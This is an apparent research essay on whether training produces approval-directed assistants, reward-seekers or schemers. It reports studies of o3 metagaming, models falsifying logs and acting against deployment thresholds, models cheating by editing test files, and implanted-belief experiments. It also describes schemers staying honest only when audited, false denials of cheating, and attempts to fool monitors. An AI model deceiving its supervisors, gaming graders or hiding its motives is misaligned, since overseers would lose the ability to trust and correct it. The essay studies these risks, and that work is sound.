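The table compares an approval-directed assistant, an approval-seeker and a schemer. They behave differently only when the person checking their work becomes too busy to do so and they get a chance to mislead her. The schemer wants control of the firm's payments next year, and does good work because the firm will give that job to an assistant it trusts.

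| Assistant | She checks the statements | She reads only the summary page, but an auditor will check next spring | She reads only the summary page, and nobody will ever check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed | Reports the gaps | Reports the gaps | Reports the gaps |
| Approval-seeker | Reports the gaps | Invents invoice numbers | Invents invoice numbers |
| Schemer | Reports the gaps | Reports the gaps | Invents invoice numbers |

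A schemer stays honest when it expects an audit, because it would lose the job if it were caught. A test that gives a model one chance to mislead its supervisor may therefore expose an approval-seeker but make a schemer look approval-directed.

### The case that training favours the rating itself

Real supervisors make mistakes during training too. Suppose the supervisor checks the statements in a fraction q of weeks, and the assistant can tell which weeks those are. The approval-directed assistant averages 8q + 6(1 − q), and the approval-seeker averages 8q + 9(1 − q). The approval-seeker leads by 3(1 − q), which is zero only if she always checks. If she checks 19 weeks out of 20, the lead is only 0.15 points, but over a long training run many small adjustments would favour the approval-seeker.

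Christiano himself made a general version of this argument in 2022. He expected a model with a sophisticated understanding of the world to do better by choosing actions it predicts will bring reward than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expected gradient descent to gradually come to favour the aim of getting reward.

That aim is also useful in every kind of task. Working out what the grader wants helps with essays and programs as well as bookkeeping, whereas a habit of matching payments to invoices helps only with bookkeeping. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect models to become more reward-seeking as companies do more reinforcement learning. They also think the motive may be hard to remove, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader wants gets full reward, so training doesn't penalise it.

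### Reward as a builder of habits

Christiano was replying to Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which argues that reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents that mainly want reward. In Turner's view, reward strengthens whatever processing led to it. He imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a bin. The robot is processing trash and bins at that moment, so pressing the button strengthens habits such as picking up trash that appears in the middle of its view.

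Later, the robot learns what the button does. Turner asks why it would want to seize the button when all its decisions so far have come from habits about trash. Pressing the button would only make it more likely to press the button again, and no trash would get put away. A robot that could foresee this would have a reason to leave the button alone.

Training that selects for high reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for agents that want the reward, the goal or red things. The usual objection is that selecting for high reward must produce agents that want it. Turner answers, much as Christiano had in 2014, that evolution didn't make people want above all to spread their genes, although it selected for that.

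Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will arrive at the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that they require far more exploration than any real agent could do. With that much exploration, a person could discover a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world and become addicted. A real agent that never tries to tamper with its reward gets no reinforcement for tampering.

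Christiano replied that reward would have to match task completion perfectly in practice for incomplete exploration to produce an agent that wants to complete the task. He considered this an extremely strong condition. In the firm, it would require the supervisor to always check. The experiments with misled raters suggest that models readily find the cases that people don't check.

Turner's argument is also weaker for language models than for the robot. Language models are pretrained on text about tests, graders and rewards, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about them from the start. Turner acknowledged in the essay that he had not analysed this case, and he has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more plausible. He had also acknowledged that training on a broad mix of tasks might strengthen reward-based thinking, because such thinking is useful in all of them.

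Even if Turner is right, his argument doesn't show that training on approval would produce Christiano's agent. If training on ratings need not make a model want ratings, it need not make the model consult its overseer either. The assistant might just acquire good bookkeeping habits. It would not want to deceive its supervisor, but it would also have no general tendency to accept correction because she would endorse it. That tendency was one of Christiano's main reasons for wanting approval-direction.

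### Weighing motives by the behaviour they cause

Mallen's behavioral selection model gives a way to compare these possibilities by working out what behaviour each motivation would cause, and whether that behaviour would help the motivation keep its influence over the AI. As Redwood Research explains, the method starts with a diagram of causes and effects. In the firm, careful matching leads to accurate books, which lead to a high rating. The rating causes training to reinforce the assistant's current way of thinking, which then influences what the assistant does in deployment. That influence has further consequences, such as control of the firm's payments.

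A motivation can aim at any point in this chain. Schemers aim at the consequences of having influence. Fitness-seekers aim at the influence itself or something just before it, such as the rating. A third possibility is a "kludge", a collection of drives aimed at earlier steps, such as a dislike of unmatched payments and a liking for correct totals. Turner's trash-collecting robot has motives of this kind.

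All three can produce behaviour that is almost impossible to improve through training, so the outcome depends on which motives training builds most easily. A single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage over a kludge, because training reinforces it in more situations. A schemer also has a single goal, but it must also reason that it should seek high ratings only while they serve its long-term plan. If training never requires this reasoning, the model might lose it and come to seek high ratings for their own sake. Redwood Research regards this outcome as far from certain.

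Christiano's agent is hard to place in this causal chain. The supervisor never enters the rating she would give on reflection, so the training algorithm cannot use it and it doesn't cause anything. Training preserves a model's interest in that rating only to the extent that the rating matches the one she enters, so the approval-directed assistant is at a disadvantage whenever she enters a mistaken rating.

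Developers may be able to reduce the disadvantage with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the behaviour that raters mistakenly reward is acceptable. If the prompt says that an exercise tests only the layout of the summary page and that invented invoice numbers are fine, the approval-directed assistant could invent them with its overseer's consent and get the same rating of nine as the approval-seeker. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that the technique helps but can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

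### Whether a reward-seeker would look beyond the episode

A model that wants ratings might want them only for the current episode, or for every future copy of itself. In 2026, AI safety researchers discussed which is more likely. A model that wants ratings for its future copies would be much more dangerous because, like a schemer, it would have reason to hide its motives, protect its deployment and help other copies gain power.

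The wider motive, in which a model also cares about its other copies' rewards, might arise first. Much of the text that models learn from refers to an AI system by name as a single thing, so a model may think of all its copies as itself. If training episodes never affect one another, a model with the wider motive behaves exactly like one without it, so training does not push the model to lose that motive.

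But episodes can affect one another. For example, developers may train a model to do a task and then reward it separately for honestly confessing if it cheated. Redwood Research counts the confession as its own episode because it is rewarded separately. A model that wants high ratings in future might deny cheating so that the developers don't fix the flaw it exploited, even though it would lose reward for the false denial. A model that cares only about the current episode would confess.

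This pressure could narrow the model's concern to the current episode or teach the model to conceal its wider concern. Narrowing may take only a small adjustment, because the two motives share nearly all their structure. A model that wants rewards for its copies will also often be tempted to help them, and each time it does, it exposes its motive to training. But a reward-seeker already pays close attention to how people supervise it, which is much of what concealment requires. The wider motive could also return after training if copies leave notes for one another.

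The narrow motive seems somewhat more likely in near-future models, because they are probably still poor at hiding a motive through a whole training run. There is little direct experimental evidence on this.

Under myopic training such as MONA, each step of a long task is its own episode, and the steps constantly affect each other. An assistant that cares about later ratings will be tempted to design the vague summary page, accepting a lower rating now for a higher one the next week. Each time it gives in, training works against the motive. Myopic training should therefore weaken far-sighted approval-seeking faster than ordinary training, unless the assistant learns to resist the temptation until deployment.

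But myopic training doesn't favour Christiano's agent over an approval-seeker that cares only about the current step. Both would design the detailed page. They behave differently only when an action can mislead the supervisor about that same action, and then the approval-seeker still gets the higher rating. Redwood Research likewise says only that MONA favours models that care about the return of a single action over ones that care about the whole episode. Myopic training could also produce a kludge.

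Redwood Research suggests that developers could make such a model more useful in deployment by reducing the approval term to almost zero and telling the model so. Every action's return would then equal the reward for the whole task, and the model would coordinate its steps to earn it. This would also restore the incentive to prepare a hack several steps ahead.

### How current models respond to their graders

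The easiest evidence to collect is what models write while they reason. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI (2026) tracked its o3 model through part of the training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The researchers counted how often the model reasoned about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario in its prompt. They call this metagaming, after tabletop game players who use knowledge their characters don't have.

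Metagaming became more common during training, in both ability tests and alignment tests. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, since metagaming also rose in a test where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

In one transcript, the model considers which answer to a safety board would maximise its final reward, and writes that "we only care about grade for this conversation". An approval-seeker that cares only about the current episode might reason this way. However, OpenAI cautions that the chain of thought doesn't directly reveal why the model took misaligned actions.

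Another test suggests that the model considered consequences beyond the episode. The model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. It talked about evaluation more as training went on in this version, but not in a version where scoring below the threshold would block deployment, so doing well was safe. The share of samples with misaligned behaviour rose from 1.7% before safety training to 10.8% in the released o3. OpenAI thinks the released model was at least partly motivated by the consequences for its deployment or its abilities, which a model seeking only reward within the episode would ignore.

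OpenAI also observed very little successful reward hacking in the training environments over this period. This is weak evidence against the idea that models learn to think about graders because cheating is rewarded. Working out what a hidden test will check also helps a model complete tasks honestly, and that may be enough to reinforce the habit.

Safety training had mixed effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify regulatory logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a related experiment with o3 and its earlier checkpoints, tentatively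 concluded that safety training undoes a drive towards reward "or at least" masks it.

A model can also reason about its grader and then ignore the grader's preferences. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their experiments with invented documents. Those experiments give better evidence about causes than transcripts do, because they changed what models believed and measured how the models then behaved.

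Most of the experiments involved harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy of a model learned from the documents that the grader rewards single quotation marks and users prefer double, and another copy learned the reverse. Højmark and colleagues set the two preferences against each other because an earlier version with only one preference had failed. Models that learned what one authority preferred tended to assume that others would agree, so a model that followed the grader's preference might have been trying to please users.

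The researchers compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They tested every pair at four points in o3's training, on 14 sets of programming tasks. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more often, while preferences among the other three changed little. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on some of the longer tasks.

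Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose motives they had reason to think they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research's training had led to cheat by editing test files. On short Python problems, this training increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in another open model, Kimi K2.5.

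The documents never mentioned test files, so the cheating models seem to have learned something more general than one trick. The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks, using checkpoints without safety training. Redwood Research describes current models' misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

### Telling the motives apart

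Researchers could let a model choose between completing a task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task, by altering its rating when it believes nobody will notice. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers the second option. An approval-directed model should finish the task, because its overseer would, on reflection, disapprove of tampering even if she never discovered it. If a model understands this and still keeps taking the reward, it is not approval-directed.

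A model that took the reward could be either an approval-seeker or a schemer, since a schemer that felt safe might also take a reward that served its plans. A refusal would show even less. As in an honest test, the model might refuse because it wants sincere approval instead of a number, or because it suspects a trick.

Such suspicion is a practical problem. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 saw a conflict between a grader's and a user's preferences, decided that it was a test and wrote the code as the user wanted. A model in the *Toy Environment* experiment guessed the opposite, reasoning that a warning about manual review was a bluff because the dataset was too large for people to check. Redwood Research adds that some models might act as if they were in training however strong the evidence against it, because a model that relaxes when it thinks it is ungraded will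 sometimes be mistaken. Such a model would treat the unnoticed opportunity as another graded task.

Changing a model's beliefs through training documents avoids some of this suspicion, because the beliefs never appear in a prompt. The existing experiments set the grader against other authorities, so they cannot distinguish an approval-seeker from an approval-directed agent that treats the grader as its overseer. A variation could set the marks a grader gives against the grader's judgement after a long review. One copy of the model would learn that graders give the highest marks to work that looks complete but, after a long review, say that honest reports deserved them. The other copy would learn the reverse. In each copy, an approval-seeker should produce the kind of work it believes gets the highest marks, while an approval-directed agent should produce the kind it believes graders favour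 after review.

Further documents could claim that developers retire any model with very high marks. A model that wants high marks for their own sake should still pursue them, while one that wants them as a way to gain influence should stop. But if a model didn't change its behaviour, the result would be hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues found that models often don't recall implanted beliefs during a task. They also worry that more capable models may recognise such beliefs as false.

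Inspecting a model's internal activity might reveal motives that it never states. Højmark and colleagues describe such evidence from the AI company Anthropic. A monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed, mainly in style and presentation, and its training reward fell.

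This shows that thoughts about a grader can affect behaviour without appearing in a model's written reasoning. It doesn't show that the model wants the grader's approval, because an approval-directed agent also has to represent its overseer's judgement. Researchers would need to find out how the model uses that representation, which is much harder than detecting that it exists. In the firm, they could test how the assistant evaluates a plan to change the supervisor's standards. If the assistant favours the plan more because her future ratings would be more generous, it is treating approval as an outcome to bring about.

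Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2020 that overseers use tools for inspecting neural networks to verify a simpler property, myopia, which means that the model cares only about the answer it is giving now. They would check throughout training, with help from a more capable overseer built out of the model itself. Hubinger wanted to prevent deception from developing because a model that is already deceptive might deceive the people who inspect it.

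A reliable check of this kind would rule out schemers and far-sighted approval-seekers, including those that only act myopically during training. It would not separate an approval-directed agent from a model that wants a high rating for its current answer, since both are myopic. Developers could also spoil the check by training the model to pass it, as they can with other monitors. Because of this risk, OpenAI's researchers are using the thoughts about graders that models still write openly to test other ways of detecting such thoughts.
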